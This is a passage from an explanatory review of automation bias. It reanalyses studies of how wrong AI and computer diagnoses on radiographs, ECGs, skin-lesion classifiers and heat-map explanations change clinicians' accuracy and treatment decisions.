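But readers could have accepted the better model's suggestions more often without trusting it more. A correct suggestion often directs the reader to a tumour that is visible once they look, so readers should accept correct suggestions more often than wrong ones. The better model made more correct suggestions, which would raise its overall acceptance rate even if readers judged each suggestion on its merits. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare how often readers followed each model's wrong suggestions. If trust is the reason, readers are more likely to accept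 each mistake a better AI makes, although it makes fewer of them.

The evidence for a difference between 67% and 59% is also fairly weak. The p value would be about 0.03 if all 720 cases were independent, but they came from only 30 readers who looked at the same radiographs. *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* (Morton, 2023) reports that none of the measured reader characteristics, including expertise, experience with AI and attitudes towards it, significantly affected accuracy with AI.

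### Errors in AI-written draft reports

Some newer software drafts the whole radiology report. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares reviewing such a draft to checking a trainee's report. If software puts a false mark on an image, the radiologist still has to write the finding into the report before it can affect the patient. But if a draft includes a false finding or omits a real one, the error stays in the report unless the radiologist corrects it.

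AI-drafted reports can be about as accurate as radiologists' own. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found incorrect sentences in 12.3% of the AI's reports and 11.0% of the original ones. In a larger study described in the systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewers found false positives in 11.3% of AI reports and 9.7% of radiologists' reports, and false negatives in 18.5% and 17.8%. Some other models are much worse. According to RSNA, Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham found hallucination rates from 5% to 55% in different models.

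In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) planted such errors in simulated AI drafts to find out how many would remain after a radiologist's check. They used chest CT scans, which take longer to report than radiographs. One radiologist and two residents reported 20 scans, both with a simulated draft and with the usual template, which describes everything as normal until the reader edits it. Half the drafts contained one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding.

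Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the drafts. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with a draft and 0.38 with the template, but the difference was not statistically significant. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts can save time without lowering accuracy, even when they contain errors.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The averages correspond to about eight errors in 30 reports with a draft and 11 in 29 reports with the template. With so few errors, the true rate with drafts could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% lower to 75% higher than with the template. The average for drafts also combines those with and without planted errors. Correct drafts listed the patient's real findings, so they could have prevented enough errors to hide the harm from incorrect drafts. The researchers compared the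 two kinds of draft separately and found no significant differences, but only about 15 reports started from a draft with errors.

The control group's template may also have made the drafts look safer. It includes statements that there is no mass in the lungs and no fluid around them, for example, so a reader who overlooks a lung tumour signs a statement that there is no mass. For readers with drafts, the software highlighted every abnormal finding, real or invented. This made an invented nodule easy to notice and check, but a nodule missing from the draft had no highlight. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company.

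Studies of AI-drafted reports for chest radiographs have mostly measured speed and acceptance. Hong and colleagues had five radiologists interpret 756 radiographs, and the drafts cut reading time by about a quarter, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). Radiology Business's *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* adds that the share of drafts approved without changes rose considerably during the study. The radiologists may have learned that the drafts were usually right, or they may have checked them less carefully. Only a count of the errors left in the approved reports could show which happened, because acceptance rates would look the same either way.

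Readers do not always rely too much on the AI. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes an experiment in which eight readers, including medical students, reported on 35 bedside chest radiographs. AI-assisted structured reports made them more accurate. But the AI alone was more accurate than the readers who used it, according to *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), the paper on the experiment. When these readers departed from the AI's findings, they must have introduced more errors than they corrected.

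### False alarms and missed disease

Bernstein and colleagues compared radiologists' readings under each kind of wrong AI output with unaided readings of the same radiographs. When the AI result was saved and no box was shown, unnecessary CT requests rose by 35 percentage points and missed cancers by 30. The increases are similar, but the relative loss of accuracy was greater for healthy patients. Accuracy on these patients fell by 71%, from 48.6% without AI to 14.0% with the wrong output. For patients with cancer, it fell by 31%, from 97.3% to 67.0%.

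The false "Abnormal" label may have been more persuasive because half of the radiologists' unaided readings already favoured a scan for these patients, so the label often confirmed an existing suspicion. The cancers were easy to see, so accepting "Normal" meant disregarding a visible abnormality. Ordering a CT scan is also the more cautious choice when a radiologist is unsure. The 71% and 31% therefore reflect these 12 radiographs more than false alarms and missed disease in general.

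Other evidence on false alarms is mixed. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that four commercial chest X-ray tools increased false positives without improving accuracy, though some radiologists saved 6 to 17 seconds per case. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers raised fewer false alarms when the AI made false marks. Those readers saw a suspicion score with each mark, while the readers in Bernstein's study saw the word "Abnormal" with no indication of uncertainty.

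The balance between unnecessary CT scans and missed cancers depends mostly on how common the disease is. The following estimates assume that software makes errors at the rates Aggarwal and colleagues found, and that each wrong output has the effect Bernstein and colleagues measured when the result was saved and no box was shown. If 1% of 1,000 patients had cancer, false "Abnormal" labels would lead to about 38 unnecessary scans and false "Normal" labels to 0.4 missed cancers, or about 95 scans per missed cancer. If 10% had cancer, there would be about 34 unnecessary scans and four missed cancers, or roughly nine scans per missed cancer. The scan estimates are probably too high, because most healthy patients' radiographs look less suspicious than the eight in the experiment, so radiologists should find it easier to reject false alarms on them.

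## Wrong computer diagnoses on electrocardiograms

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard 12-lead version shows the same heartbeats from 12 angles, and clinicians use the shape and timing of the waves to recognise disturbed rhythms, heart attacks and other disease. Nearly all modern ECG machines offer a computer diagnosis, and most manufacturers provide only one, according to *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017).

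A clinician may read the computer's printed diagnosis on an electrocardiogram before looking at the waves. Cairns (2017) warns that even experts can settle on a diagnosis from their first impression and miss a second abnormality. A printed diagnosis can create that first impression. For example, someone who reads "atrial fibrillation" may look for irregular beats, find some and stop looking, although occasional extra beats also make a rhythm irregular.

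Many hospital ECG programs are rule-based. They measure features such as the heart rate and the intervals between waves, then apply fixed criteria, so a clinician can check the result against the tracing. Deep-learning programs learn patterns from large collections of recordings. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that human readers are poorly equipped to see some of these patterns. The evidence on misleading ECG output comes mostly from rule-based programs and from wrong diagnoses that researchers planted.

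Clinicians also misread many ECGs without any help. A review of 78 studies, summarised by the medical publisher NEJM, found that average accuracy was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology fellows.

### Nine thousand readings by 30 fellows

In an early experiment by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), 30 residents read 23 ECGs with or without computer diagnoses. According to Novotny and colleagues, wrong diagnoses significantly influenced the residents. Novotny and colleagues later ran a much larger experiment at a hospital in Brno, Czech Republic.

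The participants were 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties, such as oncology and gastroenterology. All 30 regularly worked in the emergency department. Each fellow read the same 100 ECGs three times, at four-week intervals, for a total of 9,000 readings. In one round, the ECGs had no diagnosis. In another, each ECG had a single diagnosis, which was deliberately wrong for half of the ECGs, and the fellows could confirm it or write their own. In the last round, they chose from four diagnoses, one of which was right. Three experienced cardiologists had agreed on the correct diagnoses beforehand.

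Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) analysed the same readings in *Automation bias in medicine* and reported that accuracy dropped by 43.20% among cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the others when the computer's diagnosis was wrong. *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms* (2018), a conference talk about the experiment, gives the underlying percentages, which show that these drops are differences in percentage points between ECGs with a right diagnosis and ECGs with a wrong one. Like the gaps in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, they combine the harm from wrong output with the benefit of right output.

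The fellows' unaided readings make it possible to separate the two, at least roughly. Novotny and colleagues fitted a regression in which the odds of a correct answer were 1.40 times as high without a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.60). The comparison group appears to be ECGs with one wrong diagnosis, the only condition without its own odds ratio. Cardiology fellows were right on 41.7% of those, so their estimated odds of a correct unaided answer are

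$$\frac{0.417}{0.583}\times 1.40\approx 1.00$$

which means an accuracy of about 50%. The table applies the same method to the other fellows and to the round with four diagnoses.

| Diagnosis shown with the ECG | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
|---|---|---|
| One, right | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| Four, one of them right | about 76% (estimate) | about 63% (estimate) |
| None | about 50% (estimate) | about 35% (estimate) |
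| One, wrong | 41.7% | 27.4% |

By these estimates, a wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy by seven or eight points, while a correct one raised it by about 35 points for cardiology fellows and 52 for the others. Most of the published "drop" therefore comes from the gain with correct diagnoses. The larger gain also explains why average accuracy rose in the round with single diagnoses, even though half of them were wrong.

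The estimates could easily be several points off. For ECGs with a correct computer diagnosis, the method gives 89% and 80%, while the true figures are 84.9% and 86.4%. The regression also adjusts for confidence and experience, and the interval around the 1.40 may be too narrow if the analysis did not account for each fellow contributing 300 readings. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, since Novotny and colleagues also found a significant loss when they compared each group with its own unaided readings.

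Cardiology fellows accepted 30.7% of the wrong diagnoses and the other fellows accepted 42.3%. Both shares are far larger than the estimated loss, presumably because the fellows would have misread many of those ECGs anyway. Bond and colleagues conclude that automation bias is stronger in less expert physicians, which is plausible, but the difference in acceptance could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The estimates in the table don't test this conclusion because the regression applies the same odds ratio to both groups.

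These fellows also had no patient history to check the computer's diagnosis against. In an emergency department, a clinician who sees a computer diagnosis of "acute infarction" on the ECG of a healthy 25-year-old with a sprained ankle has an obvious reason to doubt it.

### Confidence after a wrong diagnosis

The fellows rated their confidence in each reading from 1 to 10. When cardiology fellows read an ECG correctly, their average confidence was 8.40 if the computer's printed diagnosis was right and 7.76 if it was wrong. For the other fellows, the averages were 7.47 and 7.05. These small differences suggest that a wrong diagnosis can create doubt even when it does not change the reading.

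Confidence was only weakly correlated with accuracy, and wrong computer diagnoses weakened the correlation further. According to the conference talk, it fell from 0.256 to 0.198 for cardiology fellows and from 0.190 to 0.151 for the others, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Cardiology fellows also remained more confident than the others when their readings were wrong in ways that could have led to harmful treatment or left an emergency untreated.

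Bond and colleagues used readers' confidence, age, experience and specialty to predict whether a reading was correct. Their best model was right 64.67% of the time, only 6.56 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome, so a hospital could not find the misled readings by asking its doctors how sure they were.

### Four diagnoses instead of one

Novotny and colleagues suggest that ECG machines should print several possible diagnoses to weaken anchoring. A reader given one diagnosis tends to ask whether the tracing fits it, and a tracing can fit a wrong diagnosis in several respects. If the machine prints four, the reader has no single starting point and has to look for features that distinguish them. Novotny and colleagues describe this as a move from automatic intuition to deliberate reasoning.

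The experiment only weakly supports this idea. The round with four diagnoses always came last, when the fellows were seeing the same 100 ECGs for the third time. They had received no feedback and at least four weeks had passed since the previous round, but Novotny and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have helped.

The format also made the task easier. In the other rounds, fellows could write any diagnosis, but here they chose from four that always included the right one. A fellow who could not read the ECG at all would still be right a quarter of the time by guessing. If the cardiology fellows had recognised the 50% of ECGs they could read unaided and guessed on the rest, they would have scored about 63%, and the other fellows about 51%. Blind guessing could therefore account for roughly half the estimated improvement over unaided reading, and ruling out one or two implausible options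 would account for more.

Novotny and colleagues also argue that the list made both groups more diligent, citing how well confidence matched accuracy in this round. The match was best in this round only for cardiology fellows, whose correlation between confidence and accuracy was slightly higher with four diagnoses (0.23) than with none (0.21). For the other fellows, the correlation was lower with four (0.18) than with none (0.21), so the list did not improve their judgment of their own accuracy.

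The experiment's most important limitation for studying wrong output is that every list included the right diagnosis. A real program will sometimes list four wrong diagnoses, and a clinician who has carefully compared them may feel more certain that one of them is right. A fairer test would randomise the order of the rounds, let readers reject every option and include lists without the right answer.

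### Wrong treatment after a correct reading

A computer diagnosis can affect treatment even if it doesn't change how the clinician reads the ECG. Southern and Arnsten tested this in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009). They gave 105 residents a short case description and one ECG. Some copies of the ECG included a false computer diagnosis of acute ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle), and the others had no computer interpretation.

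The false statement had no significant effect on how residents read the ECG (p = 0.62). But 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow through the heart's arteries, compared with 10% of those who did not. Among residents who read the ECG as diagnostic of ischaemia, the figures were 54% and 25%. Residents were more willing to act on this reading when it matched the computer's.

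As in the experiment with written breast imaging reports, scoring only the readings would have missed the effect on management. The study used only one ECG, so the effect could be much larger or smaller with others, and the 54% and 25% come from a subgroup in which the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048).

### False diagnoses of atrial fibrillation

In atrial fibrillation, blood clots can form in the heart and cause a stroke. Doctors often prescribe anticoagulants to prevent these clots, but the drugs increase the risk of bleeding. A false diagnosis can therefore expose a patient to that risk for no benefit.

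*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) examined 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The researchers reread the ECGs and found that 442 of the labels were wrong, affecting 382 patients. For 92 of these patients (24%), the physician who had ordered the ECG failed to correct the error.

According to the medical records, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. Forty-three had a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, which comes and goes. This diagnosis is hard to remove because a later normal ECG does not rule it out.

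*Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* (Bittencourt, 2025), an editorial, states that physicians in a 2004 study, apparently the one by Bogun and colleagues, left more than two-thirds of the false diagnoses uncorrected. Bogun and colleagues' abstract gives 24%, so physicians corrected about three-quarters.

A later study from Swedish primary care, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019), also included atrial flutter, a related rhythm.

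| | Bogun and colleagues | Swedish primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the computer labelled | 1,085 | 988 |
| Patients with a false label | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| False labels the physician did not correct | 92 | 36 |
| Uncorrected, as a share of false labels | 24% | 40% |
| Uncorrected, as a share of all labelled patients | 8.5% | 3.6% |

The Swedish physicians corrected a smaller share of the computer's errors, but fewer patients were left with a false diagnosis because the computer made far fewer errors. Twelve of the Swedish patients received anticoagulants they did not need. Physicians may check a more reliable program less carefully, as research on automation complacency would predict. The Swedish physicians may also have had less practice in reading ECGs, or the remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

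Neither study has an unaided baseline, so the 92 and the 36 are upper limits on the number of false diagnoses that the software caused. But unlike the experiments, the studies provide evidence that uncorrected computer errors reached real patients and changed their treatment.

### Corrections in routine practice and missed heart attacks

Physicians often overrule ECG software. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 159,630 computer reports from a Los Angeles hospital with the versions physicians signed. The physicians had changed 31.3% of the computer reports. They deleted "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of the reports that contained it and "inferior infarct" from 32.0%.

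In Chiu and colleagues' study, physicians deleted terms related to ischaemia 7,290 times and added them only 869 times. This may be because the program overdiagnoses heart disease, or because physicians search less carefully when it reports nothing. The study had no reference standard, so it does not show how many unchanged reports were wrong.

Physicians changed 42.2% of the computer's reports in 2011–12 but only 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues think the fall may reflect better software, but growing trust in the software would also lower the share. They also report that less experienced physicians accepted more reports, but the rate of changes did not rise steadily with experience. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%.

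There is less evidence on how clinicians respond when the computer misses disease. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (2021) cites a study of 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital, in which a program missed 42 of 100 heart attacks of a type that needs urgent treatment. The program's most common statements on the missed cases were that the data quality prevented interpretation or that the ECG was abnormal but unconfirmed. Neither should reassure a clinician as much as "normal ECG" would. The study tested only the software, so it does not show how many heart attacks clinicians missed because of the program's errors.

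Average results can hide such errors. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023) had 892 participants read 30 ECGs without a computer report and then the same 30 with one. Accuracy improved by 15.1%, and every professional group benefited. The reports always came in the second round, so repetition may have contributed to the gain.

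### Deep-learning ECG tools

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how wrong output from a deep-learning ECG tool affects clinicians' diagnoses. Research on these tools has often compared the software with clinicians working alone. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (2025) reviews several of these comparisons and reports that the AI had higher sensitivity and specificity than the clinicians. Such comparisons cannot measure how often clinicians would catch the software's errors.

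Clinicians may be unable to catch some of these errors from the ECG itself. A deep-learning tool can analyze an apparently normal ECG and estimate that the patient's heart has begun to pump weakly, or that atrial fibrillation will develop later. A cardiologist who rereads the tracing may see nothing that confirms or refutes the estimate. An ultrasound scan can reveal that the tool was wrong to predict a weak heart, but a patient whose weak heart the tool missed may never have the scan.

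## Wrong classifications of skin lesions

Software for skin lesions often shows a probability for each of several diagnoses, whereas an ECG machine usually prints one. The clinician looks at a single image, which is an ordinary photograph or a magnified view through a dermatoscope (a handheld lens with its own light), and chooses among conditions that can look alike. For example, a dark spot may be a melanoma (a cancer that can spread and kill) or a nevus (an ordinary mole).

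Suppose the software looks at a melanoma and gives an 80% probability of a nevus and a 12% probability of a melanoma. The top diagnosis is wrong, and a clinician who reads only that may leave the cancer untreated. But 12% is a good reason to act, because British GPs should refer a patient urgently if the probability of cancer is 3% or higher, according to Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*.

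If the software names only one diagnosis, the clinician cannot see the probabilities it estimated. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reports that an AI tool detected skin cancer with high sensitivity, but its named diagnosis matched the final pathology in only 28.6% of cases. One possible reason is that the tool names melanoma even when it estimates a 5% chance of melanoma and a 95% chance of a nevus, because missing a melanoma is the worse mistake. Such a label would be wrong 19 times out of 20 by design, and it would mislead a clinician who took it for the most likely diagnosis.

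### Switched probabilities

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, trained a neural network to sort pigmented lesions into seven categories, three malignant and four benign. The network gives each category $k$ a score $z_k$ and converts the seven scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{7}e^{z_j}}$$

A category that scores three points higher than another gets a probability 20 times as high, so a moderate error in the scores can look like near certainty on the screen. The probabilities also add up to 100% even if the patient has a disease outside the seven categories. The network was right 76.2% of the time on standard images, but only 53.9% of the time on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin. Some of those photographs showed kinds of lesion missing from the training images.

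Tschandl and colleagues deliberately created faulty output to find out how it affects readers. If the network gave the correct diagnosis the highest probability, they switched the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest instead. For example, a nevus that the network had rated 85% nevus and 1% vascular lesion might appear as 85% vascular lesion. The 155 readers diagnosed each image online without help, then saw the seven probabilities and diagnosed it again. Each test included two images with switched probabilities among others with the network's real output.

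On the switched images, the median reader's accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points from the unaided level. On standard images with unaltered output, it rose by 9.5 points.

Sixty-five of the readers had used a dermatoscope for less than a year, and 14 had used one for more than ten years. Tschandl and colleagues plot the results for five levels of experience but don't give the number for each, and they conclude that every group was susceptible. *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, a commentary on the experiment by Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, adds that novices and experts alike were less accurate with the faulty AI than without AI. Because the most experienced group had only 14 readers, the evidence that experts are vulnerable is stronger than the evidence that they lose as much accuracy as novices.

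The loss from real failures could be larger or smaller than 6.3 points. It could be larger because real networks tend to confuse lesions that look alike, while a random wrong diagnosis is often absurd and easy to reject. It could be smaller because the researchers switched the probabilities on images that the network had classified correctly. People probably find those images easier too, so the readers had more correct answers to lose than they would on images that the network misclassifies.

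### Confident and hesitant first answers

Tschandl and colleagues examined confidence in a separate experiment with 302 readers, in which the AI worked normally and raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The results show when readers defer to the AI's probabilities, but most of the AI's advice was correct.

When a reader's first diagnosis differed from the AI's top one, the reader switched to the AI's in 685 of 1,313 cases (52%), according to the counts on one of the paper's plots. Readers switched more often when the AI gave its own diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. They typically kept their diagnosis only if the AI ranked it second or third. Readers should therefore abandon a correct first diagnosis more often when the AI gives a wrong one a probability of 90% than when it gives it 40%, particularly if the AI ranks the right diagnosis near the bottom of its list.

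The researchers used speed as a proxy for confidence, counting an answer as confident if the reader gave it faster than their own average.

| Readers and cases | Changed a confident first answer | Changed a hesitant first answer |
|---|---|---|
| All readers, all cases | 14.7% | 37.5% |
| Experts, when the AI's top diagnosis differed from theirs | 29.8% | 53.9% |

The figures for experts are imprecise because there were only 15 experts and the confidence intervals overlap. The least experienced readers tended to accept advice that contradicted their own diagnosis, even when they were confident in it.

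With the AI, experts' accuracy rose 13.4 points on answers they were hesitant about but did not improve on answers they were confident about (−0.7 points, 95% confidence interval −6.8 to 5.4). Yet they changed nearly 30% of the confident answers that the AI contradicted. If those changes brought no net gain, experts changed roughly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, even with a good AI.

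Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it. This would protect correct first impressions from wrong AI probabilities. But an expert can also quickly reach a confident but wrong diagnosis, for instance when a melanoma looks like an ordinary mole, and would then ignore an AI warning that could have corrected the mistake.

Readers also responded differently to false alarms and false reassurance. Some saw only the AI's probability that the lesion was malignant, and on average they switched between benign and malignant diagnoses at a probability below 25%, not at 50%. Wrongly giving a harmless mole a 30% risk could therefore be enough to change a benign diagnosis to malignant, while a much lower number would be needed to wrongly change a malignant diagnosis to benign.

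Dermatologists also look longer at an image when they disagree with the AI. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they distinguished melanomas from nevi. When shown a plain AI prediction, they made an average of 19.6 fixations if their diagnosis differed from the AI's and 14.2 if it matched. Dermatologists who accept a wrong prediction may therefore examine the image less closely than those who reject it. The difference could also arise because difficult lesions cause both more fixations and more disagreement, and no one read the images without AI for comparison.

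### General practitioners and two wrong diagnoses

GPs see far more skin complaints than skin cancers, and most have little specialist training. Micocci and colleagues tested 50 GPs, three-quarters of whom had less than five years' experience. Each GP saw a picture of each of ten lesions, with details such as the patient's age and how the lesion had changed. The GPs chose a diagnosis and a management plan, such as an urgent referral, then saw a fictitious AI's classification and could change both. The AI was wrong about two lesions, labelling a benign one malignant and a malignant one benign.

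| Lesions | Correct diagnosis, before and after AI | Correct plan, before and after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 everyday lesions, AI right | 73.6% → 86.8% | 82.4% → 90.0% |
| 3 uncertain lesions, AI right | 37.5% → 54.0% | 44.0% → 62.5% |
| 2 lesions, AI wrong | 46% → 22% | 54% → 25% |

The paper does not count the harmful switches, but its statistics reveal them. Micocci and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the answers that changed. If $b$ answers went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the usual form of the test gives

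$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Fifty GPs each diagnosed two lesions, and their accuracy fell from 46% to 22% after they saw the wrong AI classifications. Of the 100 diagnoses, therefore, 24 more changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The published McNemar statistic of 22.04, which includes a continuity correction, gives the total number of changes in correctness as $23^2/22.04=24$. This means that no diagnosis changed from wrong to right, and that the GPs changed 24 of their 46 correct diagnoses (52%) to incorrect ones.

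By the same calculation, the GPs abandoned 30 of 54 correct plans (56%) and corrected one wrong plan. Sixteen of the 30 abandoned plans were for the malignant lesion, so about a third of the GPs abandoned a correct plan for that patient.

Ordinary changes of mind can't explain losses this large, because the GPs dropped only seven of 184 correct diagnoses (4%) on the everyday lesions, where the AI was right. The 52% is also well above the 27.5% in the laryngeal study and the 35% that Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found with written dermatology questions in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

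Micocci and colleagues instead emphasise that only 10% of the GPs were able to disagree correctly with the AI's wrong diagnoses. This figure comes from an index of each GP's performance before and after the wrong advice. It doesn't mean that the AI misled the other 90%, because more than half of the diagnoses were already wrong before the GPs saw the AI's advice. At least 11 GPs (22%) gave at least one correct final diagnosis despite the wrong advice, since 22 final diagnoses were correct and no GP could contribute more than two of them.

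The high rate of harmful switches is based on only two lesions, and other lesions could give a very different rate. The GPs also knew that the test was a simulation with no real AI. With no patient at risk, they may have agreed with the simulated AI output more readily than they would in clinic.

In real consultations, an app can change the treatment without changing the diagnosis, as the false ECG report did with residents. *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, a pilot study, describes 45 consultations in which GPs saw an app's risk rating. They never changed their working diagnosis, but they changed the treatment plan in five cases. One GP had judged a seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, to be low risk, but removed it unnecessarily because the app rated it high risk. Another GP also followed the app's high-risk rating over their own judgment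 and referred the patient to a dermatologist, who found a premalignant lesion.

### How accurate a skin tool would have to be

These GPs gained an average of about 14.4 points in diagnosis and 11.7 in management on the eight lesions that the AI got right. They lost 24 points in diagnosis and 29 in management on the two it got wrong. By the break-even formula, the AI would have to be right about 62% of the time to improve their diagnoses and 71% of the time to improve their management plans. These thresholds are much higher than those for the clinicians in the laryngeal and radiography studies, which ranged from 26% to 42%.

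On realistic cases, current tools exceed those thresholds by little or not at all. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study by Anriot and colleagues that compared 652 physicians with AI models on cases from a dermoscopy test. HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts* reports that a modern model was right 72.2% of the time, an older network 56.7%, and expert dermatologists 74.2%. If the GPs' gains and losses applied to those cases, the older network would make their plans worse and the modern one would barely improve them. The comparison is rough because the cases and diagnostic options differed and the GPs' losses come from two lesions.

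### Primary care physicians with few right answers to lose

*DermINO* (2025) reports that AI assistance brought readers' diagnoses of skin disease closer to the model's predictions, which could mean that it corrected mistakes, introduced new ones or both. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, and found almost no harm to clinicians' diagnostic accuracy.

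Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name their top three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The diseases included Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. The AI was right about 79% of the time on average. Without AI, the physicians' first-listed diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points, but their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors.

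Zewe's news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. But in this experiment, that diagnosis was wrong nearly nine times out of ten. The 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions. If they were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, they had only about 44 correct diagnoses to lose. Had they abandoned 27.5% of these, as the laryngeal clinicians did, their accuracy on those cases would have fallen by about three points, which would be hard to distinguish from chance in any of the four groups that saw different forms of AI output.

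Some physicians may also have swapped one wrong diagnosis for the AI's, as clinicians did in the laryngeal study, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

A parallel experiment by Xu and colleagues, with 623 participants who had no medical background, shows how much the baseline matters. Participants only had to tell melanomas from nevi, and they were right 69.7% of the time without AI. When they saw just the AI's prediction and its confidence, their accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points if the prediction was right and fell by 14.6 if it was wrong. The break-even accuracy is therefore 63%, close to the figure for the GPs' diagnoses. The lay people had less expertise than the physicians, but they also started with many more correct answers that a wrong prediction could change, so comparing the groups doesn't isolate the effect of medical training.

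To compare training levels, Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same test as the physicians. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right, and found a higher proportion among the students than among the physicians. This measure depends heavily on skill, so less skilled participants would be classed as deferential more often even if the AI had no influence on them. For example, a physician who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the AI would still have about a 74% chance of misclassifying all of the two or three cases in which the AI was wrong.

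## Explanations, heat maps and citations attached to wrong output

Some diagnostic software gives a reason for its result, such as a heat map of the areas that most influenced the result, a written description of the finding or a list of sources. The hope is that a clinician who sees a bad reason will distrust the result. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the FDA has called on developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

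The opposing worry is that an explanation makes a wrong result more persuasive. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a paper critical of such explanations, cites evidence that they can make people worse at detecting AI errors, and favours giving users ways to verify the output instead.

Average performance doesn't show whether explanations make clinicians more likely to accept wrong AI output. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, includes 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain MRI scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%,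 which was not a significant further gain. But the heat maps may have made the surgeons more likely to accept both right and wrong predictions, which an average would hide.

### Heat maps from a biased model

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured the effect of heat maps separately for wrong AI predictions. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. The Hospitalist reports that the first two cases had no AI, the next six had AI predictions and the last had advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions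 and 231 to see predictions alone.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of pneumonia. Clinicians' baseline accuracy without AI was 73%, and AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives these figures for the cases with AI:

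| AI predictions | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased predictions, and this difference was not statistically significant. Heat maps also added 1.5 points with the standard model, so the small gain with the biased model is not evidence that clinicians recognised the bias. But the results also don't support the worry that heat maps make biased predictions more harmful, since clinicians did no worse when heat maps were shown.

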